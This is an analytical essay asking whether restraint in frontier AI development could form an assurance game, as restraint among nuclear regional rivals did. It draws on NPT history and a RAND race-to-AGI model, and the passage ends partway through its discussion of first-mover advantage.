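# Why restraint in frontier AI may lack the assurance structure of nuclear restraint

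## Assurance games, prisoner's dilemmas and what decides between them

Two rival states can each build something the other fears, such as a nuclear weapon or an AI system good enough at research, hacking or military planning to shift the balance of power between them. Each government has to choose whether to build or hold back without being sure what the other is doing. The outcome of either choice depends on what the rival chooses.

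Restraint means choosing not to build a capability, or to build it more slowly than one could. Many states have shown restraint with nuclear weapons, and all but five members of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forgo them under its terms. One explanation for why regional rivals gave up the bomb is that they were in an *assurance game*, in which each side is content to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will. On that account, the main job of diplomacy was to give each side that confidence.

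The question is whether the same holds for states developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If it does not, then inspections and reassurance will fall short, because a state might want to build even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most cognitive work that people do, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people at nearly all of it. (The assurance game also goes by other names. "Stag hunt" is the usual one in game theory, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, write of a "trust dilemma" over superintelligence.)

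### Where mutual restraint ranks

Each state has four possible payoffs: R (reward) if both hold back, T (temptation) if it builds alone, P (punishment) if both build, and S ("sucker") if it holds back while the rival builds.

In an assurance game, the order is R > T > P > S. The story behind it comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), and the standard version in international relations comes from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A group of hunters surrounds a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal that he likes less, and the others get nothing. In Jervis's application to arms, every state likes general disarmament best, then being the only one with high levels of arms, then an arms competition, and least of all being disarmed while others are armed.

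In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. In the story that illustrates it, the police can convict two suspects of only a minor crime unless one talks. A suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free, while the partner gets a very heavy sentence. Each suspect does better by talking whatever the other does, so both talk, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. A state with these preferences builds even if it fully believes its rival's promise to hold back.

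In Deadlock the order is T > P > R > S. Each side again builds regardless of what the other does, but both prefer mutual building to mutual restraint. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. An arms control agreement between them would have no common interest to protect.

All three orderings have T > P > S and differ only in where R goes. If R is above T, the game is an assurance game. If R is between T and P, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and if R is below P, it is Deadlock. Which game applies therefore depends on whether a state would rather hold back than build when its rival is holding back (R against T), and whether it would rather that neither side had the capability than that both did (R against P).

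These comparisons are easy to skip. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that a British line alone would bring a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost, while a Russian line alone would leave Britain much worse off. If both were built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He concluded that the balance of advantage lay with building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is R. By Nicholson's own reasoning, R was better than P, because two railways would cost money and cancel out, so this was not Deadlock. Whether it was an assurance game depends on whether the advantage of being the only side with a railway was worth the cost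 of building it, which the memorandum does not address.

The distinction matters because each game has a different remedy, as an essay on disarmament in E-International Relations explains. In a stag hunt, communication, credibility and verification (checking that the other party is keeping an agreement) can largely solve the problem. A prisoner's dilemma calls for an authority that can punish building, or for repeated dealings between the same players. In Deadlock, the only remedy is to change what the players value. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) similarly argues that talk can help two governments that would hold back if reassured, but not two that are known to prefer attacking whatever the other does.

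Repeated dealings are the usual hope for a prisoner's dilemma between states. A state that expects to face the same rival again may hold back today so that the rival holds back tomorrow. But Oye says this requires that the payoffs not change much from one round to the next, and calls that condition quite restrictive. Yearly military budgets meet it fairly well, but a surprise attack does not, because it alters the options in every later round. A capability that gives its first owner a lasting lead looks more like the surprise attack, which is a reason to analyse the decision to build it as a one-time choice.

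Theorists disagree about which game to suspect first. Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts who see a conflict should consider Deadlock before asking why two states failed to realise a common interest. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* suggests that the prisoner's dilemma may owe its prominence to convenience, since it has only one equilibrium and is easy to analyse. It also treats the dilemma as an extreme case of the stag hunt (or of Chicken, a game covered below), in which hostility has grown so strong that conflict is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Both warnings seem fair, but one has to look at the payoffs to determine which game a given pair of states is in.

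### How an assurance game can still end with both building

An assurance game has two stable outcomes, or equilibria. If both sides hold back, neither gains by building, because R > T. If both build, neither gains by stopping alone, because P > S. The existence of two equilibria helps explain why people have drawn opposite morals from Rousseau's hunters. Oye notes that Kenneth Waltz used the story in 1959 to show how anarchy frustrates common interests, whereas Rousseau told it to show that cooperation was possible.

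Which way a state goes depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to hold back. Call that probability q. Holding back brings qR + (1 − q)S on average, and building brings qT + (1 − q)P. Holding back is at least as good when

q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S).

Solving for q gives the *required confidence*, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is the state's best choice:

required confidence = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

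A state can make two mistakes. It loses P − S if it holds back when the rival builds, and R − T if it builds when the rival would have held back. If these losses are equal, the required confidence that the rival will hold back is one half. The worse it is to hold back alone, the closer the required confidence gets to certainty.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) shows how strong this effect can be. It compares two stag hunts that are identical except for the payoff to a hunter who goes for the stag alone, which is −1 in one version and −100 in the other. The confidence a hunter needs that the other will also go for the stag rises from one third in the first version to about 98 per cent in the second, even though both hunters still most want to hunt the stag together.

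Oye writes that in a game played once, only the ranking of the outcomes should matter in theory, not the size of the gaps between them. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma, where building is best at every value of q. In an assurance game with any doubt, the gaps matter a lot, and laboratory evidence supports this. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects and found that people chose the stag more often when the required confidence was lower, especially by the eighth round. But the relationship was loose. Among versions of the game that required between 50 and 90 per cent confidence, the share choosing the stag in round eight ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Laboratory subjects are not governments, but this suggests treating required confidence as a measure of how hard restraint is to reach rather than as a strict cutoff.

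Rivals who share the same first choice can still doubt each other. Jervis lists some reasons that apply even to the hunters: another hunter might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or might worry that a third hunter is unreliable. Voicing any of these doubts makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to expect defection. States, unlike hunters, also have the problem that a government sincerely committed to restraint cannot bind its successors.

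Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model this doubt. Each player is either "normal", with the preferences of an assurance game, or "bad", and always takes the aggressive action. Peace is possible only if neither side puts the chance of facing a bad rival above a cutoff, equal to one minus the required confidence. If everyone knows that state A is normal, but A strongly suspects that B is bad, A builds. B expects this and builds too, despite knowing that A is normal. Even when both sides' suspicions are below the cutoff, mutual building remains an equilibrium, so restraint is possible but not guaranteed.

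Baliga and Sjöström reach a bleaker result by letting governments vary by degrees in how inclined they are to arm. If there is a tiny chance that the rival is a government that always arms, governments nervous enough to act on that risk will arm too. This raises the risk for slightly less nervous governments, who also arm, and so on. With enough uncertainty about how much each side stands to gain or lose, an arms race becomes certain, even though both governments almost surely like mutual restraint best. In the same model, however, letting the two sides talk first can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero, provided that governments that always arm are rare. When they are less rare, talk can also be used to deceive. Baliga and Sjöström mention the naval accord of 1935, which limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Britain made it with Hitler, who signed treaties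 without intending to respect them.

Restraint is also more likely if a state can see its rival's move before making its own. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that taking turns favours the peaceful outcome as long as the second player rarely mistakes a peaceful move for an aggressive one. Jervis argues that a state which could survive being cheated can wait for clearer evidence, while a vulnerable one has to act on the first ambiguous sign.

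### Four quantities behind the payoffs

One way to see what determines whether R ranks first is to break the payoffs into four parts. This breakdown is an illustration, not a published model, and its numbers are hypothetical, chosen to show the logic.

- *b* is the net gain from building whatever the rival does: the income, knowledge or prestige that a capability brings, minus what it costs. It can be negative.
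- *m* is the extra gain from being the only builder.
- *v* is the loss from being the only one without.
- *d* is the danger to everyone if anyone builds.

Set the payoff from mutual restraint at zero. A state that builds alone gets b and m but lives with the danger. If both build, m disappears. A state that holds back alone suffers v, and it suffers d as well, because a catastrophe would not spare it. So:

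R = 0, T = b + m − d, P = b − d, S = −v − d.

The ordering T > P > S holds if m and b + v are both positive. The type of game then depends on how the danger, d, compares with the gains. It is Deadlock if d < b, a prisoner's dilemma if d lies between b and b + m, and an assurance game only if d > b + m. In the assurance game, the required confidence is (b + v) / (v + d − m).

The first example is a costly bomb. It absorbs money and scientists and earns nothing, so b = −2. Having it alone brings a little leverage (m = 1), facing a rival's bomb without one is bad (v = 4), and for simplicity there is no shared danger (d = 0). The second example is a profitable technology, with b = 3, m = 2, v = 4 and a shared danger d that varies.

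| Case | R | T | P | S | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly bomb, d = 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 | Assurance game | 2/3 |
| Profitable technology, d = 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −5 | Deadlock | none suffices |
| Profitable technology, d = 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma | none suffices |
| Profitable technology, d = 7 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −11 | Assurance game | 7/9 |

The bomb produces an assurance game even without shared danger. It costs more than sole possession is worth, so a state that felt sure its rival would not build would rather save the money. (If v were only 1, it would not build even against an armed rival, which is close to what Oye calls Harmony.) With the profitable technology, such a state would still have two reasons to build, b and m. Mutual restraint becomes a state's first choice only if the shared danger outweighs b and m combined.

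Crossing that line does not make restraint easy. When d is just above b + m, the required confidence is close to 1, since a state gives up almost nothing by building against a restrained rival and risks a lot by holding back alone. In the example, the required confidence is 78 per cent at d = 7 and falls to 50 per cent only at d = 12.

Even a large danger gives a state no reason to hold back when its rival builds, because the danger appears in both P and S and cancels out of the comparison between them. A state whose rival is already building faces the danger anyway, and holding back only adds v to its losses. In Chicken, by contrast, which Jervis describes, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so one who expects the other to stand firm gives way. The danger would affect the choice here too if two builders were more dangerous than one, say because racing made both of them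 careless. The extra danger would then count against building, and if it exceeded b + v it would keep a state out.

All of these quantities are governments' estimates, and Jervis stresses that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their actual vulnerability. Two governments can therefore be in different games over the same technology. Suppose one puts the danger of the profitable technology at 7 and the other puts it at 4. The second will build whatever its rival does. The first would prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, but if it knows its rival's estimate, its confidence in the rival's restraint is zero and it builds too.

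Arguments for racing often focus on v, the loss from being the only side without the technology. When the United States debated a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Russian lead. Advocates replied, in a line that Jervis quotes, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." That is a claim about v, which does not affect whether R exceeds T or P, so no increase in v can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. A larger v does raise how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. With the profitable technology at d = 7, increasing v from 4 to 14 leaves mutual restraint as both sides' first choice, but each now has to be 89 per cent sure of the other's restraint before holding back itself.

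## How far nuclear restraint among regional rivals was an assurance game

The case for an assurance game among nuclear rivals is that, for most states, a bomb was expensive and brought little if the neighbours matched it, and they wanted one mainly because they feared a neighbour would get there first. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen 1994) cites an estimate that a weapons programme would have taken three quarters of India's proposed Fourth Five-Year Plan. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) quotes the American secretary of state George Shultz's slogan that "proliferation begets proliferation", since each state that arms against its main rival creates a threat to another state. Sagan also cites an estimate that in the mid-1990s about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. Most had not built one, as one would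 expect if they were content to hold back while their neighbours did.

The conditions from the previous section, b + v > 0 and d > b + m, make the claim exact. Leave out shared danger (d = 0), as in the example of the costly bomb, and an assurance game requires

v > −b > m.

Here b is negative, so −b is the net cost of building. Being the only one without must hurt more than building costs, and building must cost more than sole possession brings. (Counting the danger of nuclear war relaxes the second half to −b > m − d, so leaving it out makes this a stricter test.)

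A state whose costs exceed v holds back whatever its rival does, and one whose costs are below m builds whatever its rival does. A state is in an assurance game only if its costs fall between m and v, which requires that it fear a rival's monopoly more than it values its own. That is plausible for a government that is satisfied with its borders and wants to be left alone, but less so for one that wants a bomb to coerce its neighbours. Sagan's likeliest examples of that motive are Iraq and possibly North Korea.

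To show that a state's restraint came from an assurance game, one therefore also has to know what the state would have done if its rival had built nuclear weapons. Leaders rarely said, but Tage Erlander, the Swedish prime minister, did. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) quotes him telling the United States in 1963 that Sweden could develop its own weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". Erlander added that Sweden had no desire to, but that this would depend on whether West Germany acquired them.

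Many other non-nuclear states held back for reasons other than confidence in a rival's restraint. Verdier thinks that Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Morocco and several others would have given up the option of nuclear weapons for much less than the NPT offered, since they were at peace with their neighbours. Egypt joined the treaty in 1981, when most governments already believed that Israel had the bomb. Taiwan gave up its weapons work even though China had nuclear weapons. Counting all non-nuclear states as examples of the assurance game therefore overstates how common it was.

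### What the treaty adds

The NPT combines a pledge, a means of checking it and a reward. Non-nuclear members promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In Article III they accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits their nuclear material and inspects their plants to check that no material goes into weapons. Article IV affirms their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members that have the technology to help share it. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests require leaving.

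The pledge alone changes the payoffs very little, because a government can break it. But it gives neighbours a public step they can take together, or that one can delay until the other has taken it.

Inspection matters more. It makes each side more confident that the other is holding back. It also gives a state early warning of a rival's programme and so time to respond, which means deception does less harm. In the example of the costly bomb (b = −2, m = 1, v = 4), the required confidence was two thirds. If warning time cuts v to 3, it falls to one half.

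Article IV lets a state give up nuclear weapons and keep its civilian reactors. Verdier treats access to nuclear technology as the treaty's reward for members, and the threat to deny fuel and equipment to outsiders as one of its penalties. Both make b more negative, because a state that builds a bomb puts its civilian programme at risk. But Sagan notes that the same article also spreads skills and materials that a member could later use to make a weapon.

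None of this worked as well as the treaty's drafters hoped. Iraq was a member under regular inspection, yet Verdier describes how, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ran a secret weapons programme that employed seven thousand people and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Its discovery led to stricter inspection rules in 1997. Verdier also finds that countries joined the treaty at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when the main nuclear exporters had stopped coordinating and inspection had stagnated. This is consistent with enforcement encouraging membership, but enforcement recovered at almost exactly the same time as the Cold War ended, and the data are not enough to separate their effects.

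### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are the best case for the assurance account. Solingen traces both nuclear programmes to nationalist governments of the early 1950s. In Argentina, Juan Perón announced that the country had mastered nuclear fusion, relying on a false claim by Ronald Richter, the Austrian physicist who ran the programme. After a coup removed Perón in 1955, the navy took over the programme and protected it for more than 35 years. In Brazil, Admiral Álvaro Alberto, the head of the National Research Council, tried to buy three uranium-enrichment centrifuge systems from West Germany in 1954.

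Both countries later refused to join the NPT, which they saw as a discriminatory tool of the nuclear powers. Neither would bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, into force on its territory. Yet neither built a bomb or threatened to, though both kept the option open. In Brazil, parts of the military ran a "parallel programme" with weapons applications, which continued even after the drafters of the 1988 constitution tried to bring all nuclear activity under democratic control.

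Argentina and Brazil began nuclear cooperation under military rule, when Presidents Jorge Videla and João Figueiredo, both generals, signed the first agreements in 1980. Their civilian successors, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, visited each other's enrichment plants, the facilities most likely to cause alarm, in 1987 and 1988. In November 1990 Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor renounced nuclear weapons and agreed on mutual inspection. Collor also closed presumed test sites.

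The two governments then set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. ABACC keeps a common account of the nuclear material in both countries and sends inspectors from each country to facilities in the other. An agreement in December 1991 also gave the IAEA access. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so each already had several years of evidence about the other when it took on the treaty's obligations.

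The sequence is close to what the theory recommends. Each step was small, each let one side see more of what the other was doing, and the most binding commitments came last. If either government had wanted a bomb regardless of what the other did, it would have had little reason to let the other's inspectors in.

The two countries may not have been in an assurance game, though. They had not fought each other since the nineteenth century, and neither threatened the other's survival. So v may have been smaller than the cost of building, in which case each would have held back even against an armed neighbour. The effort they put into mutual inspection suggests that each did care what the other was doing, but they also had investors to reassure. Solingen cites research that found that a wish for a favourable investment climate lay behind the agreement. An outside observer may be unable to tell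 whether such an agreement was meant to impress foreign lenders or to calm a rival.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan had stronger reasons to fear each other, and India also had reason to fear China. India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. India carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974. Pakistan, now facing a neighbour with greater nuclear and conventional strength, continued its own programme. Sagan presents this chain of reactions as the standard security explanation, then argues that such explanations neglect domestic politics and prestige.

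Because of this chain, India and Pakistan would have struggled to reassure each other even with good inspectors. A Pakistani promise not to build gave India no protection from China. In India's dealings with Pakistan, the value of deterring China belongs in b, because India gets it whatever Pakistan does. If that value exceeds the cost of the programme, b is positive and there is no assurance game. Pakistan also had a reason to build even if India had no bomb, because a bomb would offset India's larger conventional forces.

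Solingen doubts that China mattered much. China had pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and advocates of an Indian bomb found the Chinese threat convenient. Some officials of the ruling Congress party wanted the bomb for domestic reasons, to make up for the defeat of 1962, and polls showed majority support for it. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the structure of the game, because India would gain votes and prestige, or protection from China, whatever Pakistan did.

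General Zia ul-Haq of Pakistan proposed mutual denuclearisation in the 1980s, and in 1991 Nawaz Sharif's government proposed a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, which India neither accepted nor quite rejected. A state that preferred mutual restraint would be expected to make such offers, but a state that expected India to refuse would also risk little by making them. In July 1991 Pakistan even expressed interest in joining the NPT without India, provided that the United States restored the aid it had cut off. Taken at face value, this means Pakistan would have accepted the sucker's payoff (restraining itself while India did not) in return for aid, and that the obstacle was a lack of money rather than a lack of confidence in India.

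Outside pressure was weak at the critical time. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, as Verdier recounts, the Carter administration exempted India from sanctions and the Reagan administration kept up full military aid to Pakistan, which Washington wanted as a partner against the Soviet forces. South Asia is therefore a poor case for separating the explanations, because it lacked both the conditions for mutual confidence and a determined enforcer.

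India tested weapons openly in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within three weeks. Sharif, again prime minister, went ahead despite near-certain sanctions. The lower half of the assurance ordering (P > S) seems to have held, at least for Pakistan, but it is much less certain that the upper half did.

### Whether the structure existed beforehand

Verdier challenges the assurance account most directly, by modelling regional rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. A state that arms alone gets z − c, where z is the intensity of the rivalry and c is the cost of a bomb. A state that disarms alone gets −z. If both arm, each gets −c, and if neither does, each gets 0. In the notation used here, b = −c and m = v = z, so the condition for an assurance game becomes z > c > z, which is impossible.

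Verdier's model therefore rules out an assurance game by assumption, not as a result. With these payoffs, building brings a net gain of z − c whether or not the rival builds, so confidence in the rival's restraint does not affect the choice. Only outsiders can change that choice, and in the model they do so with as few resources as possible. They offer every state the same treaty, add private deals for states that need more persuading, and exclude and punish those that would take too much to win over.

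To test this, Verdier examined when up to 157 countries ratified the NPT. Countries in an enduring rivalry joined at a rate 41 per cent lower than similar countries without one. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent, excluding the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin America. Rio Pact members joined more slowly, and Verdier has no ready explanation for this. Both results fit the bribery model, but they would also appear if countries were playing assurance games, because intense rivalry raises v and with it the required confidence.

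A third, more telling result is that in three of Verdier's four statistical models, countries joined faster when their neighbours had already joined. The effect is weak, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and neighbours may have been responding to the same regional events. If the effect is real, it points towards assurance, whereas in the formal model a neighbour's choice does not alter the gain from building.

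Outside pressure can also create an assurance game where none existed. Suppose, again with hypothetical numbers, that two rivals each lose 2 by having a bomb (b = −2), gain 3 from being the only one with it and lose 4 from being the only one without it. Now suppose that outsiders penalize any state that builds one.

| Penalty on building | R | T | P | S | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
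| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −4 | Builds whatever its rival does |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −4 | Holds back if at least 50 per cent sure of its rival |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −5 | −4 | Holds back whatever its rival does |

A moderate penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a heavy one removes the need for assurance. The range of penalties that produces an assurance game, here from 1 to 2, is as wide as the gap between v and m. In Verdier's model that gap is zero, so a rising penalty moves states straight from the first row to the last.

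South Korea shows how strong the pressure could be. Its government considered a bomb in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and, by Solingen's account, to break off economic relations on a large scale. It also promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975. It has not built a bomb, even after North Korea first tested one in 2006, and this restraint fits the bottom row of the table.

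Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that most governments complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear states to one with many. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to coerce them. The superpowers could police these spoilers only because there were few of them. Their enforcement also gave the willing majority the confidence that cooperation in an assurance game requires. Those states could relax because they expected the superpowers to stop the rest, a point that the historian Hal Brands draws out in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017).

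Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the same forum, agrees that the superpowers colluded but disputes why. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collusion to the trouble that newly nuclear allies caused, France for Washington and China for Moscow. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb and to each superpower's ability, by the 1960s, to devastate the other. If he is right, the enforcers cooperated only once they had to accept each other's arsenals.

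Alliances explain a good deal of restraint in another way. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, distinguishes two promises that non-nuclear states have sought from nuclear powers: not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them, and to come to their aid if another state does. (These "security assurances" differ from the assurance in an assurance game, which is confidence in the rival's own restraint.) A credible promise of aid reduces v. If v falls below the cost of building, the protected state can hold back even when its rival is armed. Solingen objects that guarantees were neither necessary nor sufficient. They played no part in the decisions of Argentina, Brazil or South Africa, and superpower commitments did not stop Israel, Pakistan or North Korea. Those cases rule out a universal law, but they are compatible with Verdier's finding that guarantees made joining more likely.

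Solingen's own explanation is domestic. Governing coalitions that depended on exports, foreign loans and investment gave up nuclear ambiguity, while nationalist coalitions that favoured closed economies kept it. For the first kind of coalition, a bomb put access to markets and credit at risk and strengthened the state bureaucracies the coalition wanted to shrink. This explains the timing of policy changes better than security threats do, since policies often changed while threats stayed the same. Argentina and Brazil decisively abandoned nuclear ambiguity in 1990, under two presidents who were opening their economies. Solingen also reported in 1994 that a leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party, which opposed foreign loans and imports, had said that India would go nuclear once the party took power. The party formed a government in March 1998, and India tested in May. Sharif fits the theory less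 well, because he was the free-market leader behind Pakistan's 1991 proposals, yet he ordered Pakistan's tests after India's.

The coalition account also depends partly on outside pressure. As Solingen says, firms that import advanced computers would not care about their country's nuclear policy if it had no effect on their access to them. From the 1970s the United States, and later a group of supplier states, made that access depend on nuclear policy. Domestic politics determined how much the penalty mattered in each country.

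Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes the spread of nuclear weapons largely to dealings among suppliers, buyers and the powers that tried to thwart them. To the extent that the superpowers kept the necessary technology off the market, some states remained non-nuclear because they had no real option to build weapons, rather than out of restraint.

These accounts give the assurance game a real but limited role. Sweden's conditional position, the order of events in South America and the weak effect of neighbours' ratification all suggest that some states cared about a rival's restraint and would return it. But only some of the drawbacks that made restraint attractive came from the bombs themselves, and Washington and Moscow imposed the others. The best guess is that both kinds mattered for Argentina and Brazil. Without export controls and creditors,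 −b would have been smaller, and it is hard to say whether it would still have exceeded m.

### Strain on nuclear restraint in 2026

If restraint depended so heavily on outside support, it should weaken as that support does, and recent events partly test this. *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) observes that many of the states now most likely to seek a bomb are under American protection. It lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friends of the United States with at least some public debate about seeking one. Their neighbours have had nuclear arsenals for a long time, but these states have recently become less confident in the United States, whose government increasingly treats alliances as transactions.

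This pattern suggests that guarantees had been keeping v low. South Korea's restraint cannot depend on assurance that North Korea won't build the bomb, because North Korea already has it. If the American guarantee fails, v rises, and only the cost of building a bomb restrains South Korea.

Dalton argues that the risks of seeking a bomb are still very high. A state that tries to build one faces years in which others may try to stop it by sabotage, sanctions or air strikes, as Iran has found repeatedly. By Dalton's estimate, the danger would fade only once the state had a survivable arsenal of perhaps a hundred weapons. A democratic government would probably have to win at least one election during that time. South Korea and Japan have already suffered Chinese economic retaliation over lesser disputes. So far the strain on restraint has appeared in debate, and none of the six has openly started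 a weapons programme.

Enforcement is weaker too. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia, and argues that their competition is eroding the cooperation the whole system rested on. The NPT review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) notes that a single regional dispute had also sunk each of the conferences in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

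### Leaders and followers

Most of the states in these success stories were not leaders in nuclear technology. Solingen limits the argument to "fence-sitters", second-tier states that made their choices in an integrated world economy when the nuclear powers were already established. Solingen thinks security competition almost fully explains why the original five nuclear powers built their weapons.

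The leaders did discuss restraint early on. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. No member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The commission endorsed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

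The superpowers may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma, since two states that both liked mutual restraint best could still have failed to agree on the Baruch or Gromyko plans. Each side proposed a sequence that left the other exposed in the meantime. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened itself to inspection while the United States still had a monopoly. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before it could check that nobody else was building bombs. Sagan quotes Stalin telling Soviet scientists in August 1945, "Provide the bomb—it will remove a great danger from us." The fear of being the only one without the bomb is common to all three games, so the quotation does not show whether Stalin would have preferred a world with no bombs to a Soviet monopoly.

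The failure shows how much harder the problem was for the leaders. One of them already had the capability and would have had to give up a real advantage. There was no inspection agency with a track record. Most importantly, there was no stronger state to pressure them not to build, as the superpowers later pressured South Korea.

In most of these respects, the United States and China in frontier AI are more like the superpowers of 1946 than like Argentina and Brazil. They are the two leading developers, neither depends on a patron that could punish it for building, and neither can rely on a third party to guarantee its safety if the other gets ahead. Argentina and Brazil may be a better comparison for middle powers in AI. It is more encouraging that neither country has a monopoly comparable to the American one in 1946. But American and Soviet cooperation on proliferation succeeded mainly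 in stopping other states from building, while both countries kept and modernised their own arsenals. That precedent suggests that two leaders in AI might agree to deny a capability to everyone else, which is easier than agreeing to forgo it themselves.

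## What a state gains by being first

Two regional rivals can choose mutual restraint if being the only one with a bomb is worth less than the bomb costs. Many people expect the first state to reach AGI to gain far more than that. If they are right, a state might race even against a rival it trusts completely to hold back. Whether mutual restraint can be a state's first choice therefore depends heavily on the *first-mover advantage*, the lasting benefit of reaching a capability before rivals do.

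### A race with one winner

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models the race using four numbers. In the model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI.

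- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets there first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology as it spreads.
- *x* is the probability that a country at the baseline pace still arrives first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

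If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and bears c. If the rival accelerates, the country bears c whatever it does, and accelerating raises its chance of being first from x to 0.5, which is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B).

So racing is always the best reply to racing. It is also the best reply to restraint if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the left side, restraint is the best reply to restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the payoffs of an assurance game. The table shows both cases with the hypothetical values A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3.

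| Shared cost | R | T | P | S | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 | 7.2 | 6 | 4.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | none suffices |
| c = 2 | 7 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.8 | Assurance game | 0.6 |

The last column is a derivation from their payoff table. P − S equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), and R − T equals c minus the same amount, so the two add up to c. That gives

required confidence = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c,

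or 1.2 / 2 = 0.6 in the second row. The shared cost would have to double again, to 4, before a country could hold back with only 30 per cent confidence in its rival.

Being first is worth 6 in this example, but racing is worth only 1.2 because it raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Two governments could agree that AGI would be enormously valuable to whoever got it first and still prefer restraint, if racing did little to change who won. If racing made victory almost certain, x would be close to 0 and racing would be worth almost 3, so even c = 2 would give a prisoner's dilemma.

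In the notation of the first section, the model sets b at zero and makes m and v equal, each being (0.5 − x)(A − B). If both countries accelerate, neither gets anything for it, which is why Deadlock cannot arise here. (A repeated version of the model adds returns that arrive before AGI does.)

Two assumptions limit what we can learn from the model. One is that exactly one country gets AGI, which builds in a gap between winner and loser. If both got there within a few months of each other, A − B might be small, or even negative, since a latecomer can copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes. Abraham and colleagues consider such a second-mover advantage plausible. If it existed, a country would hold back whatever its rival did.

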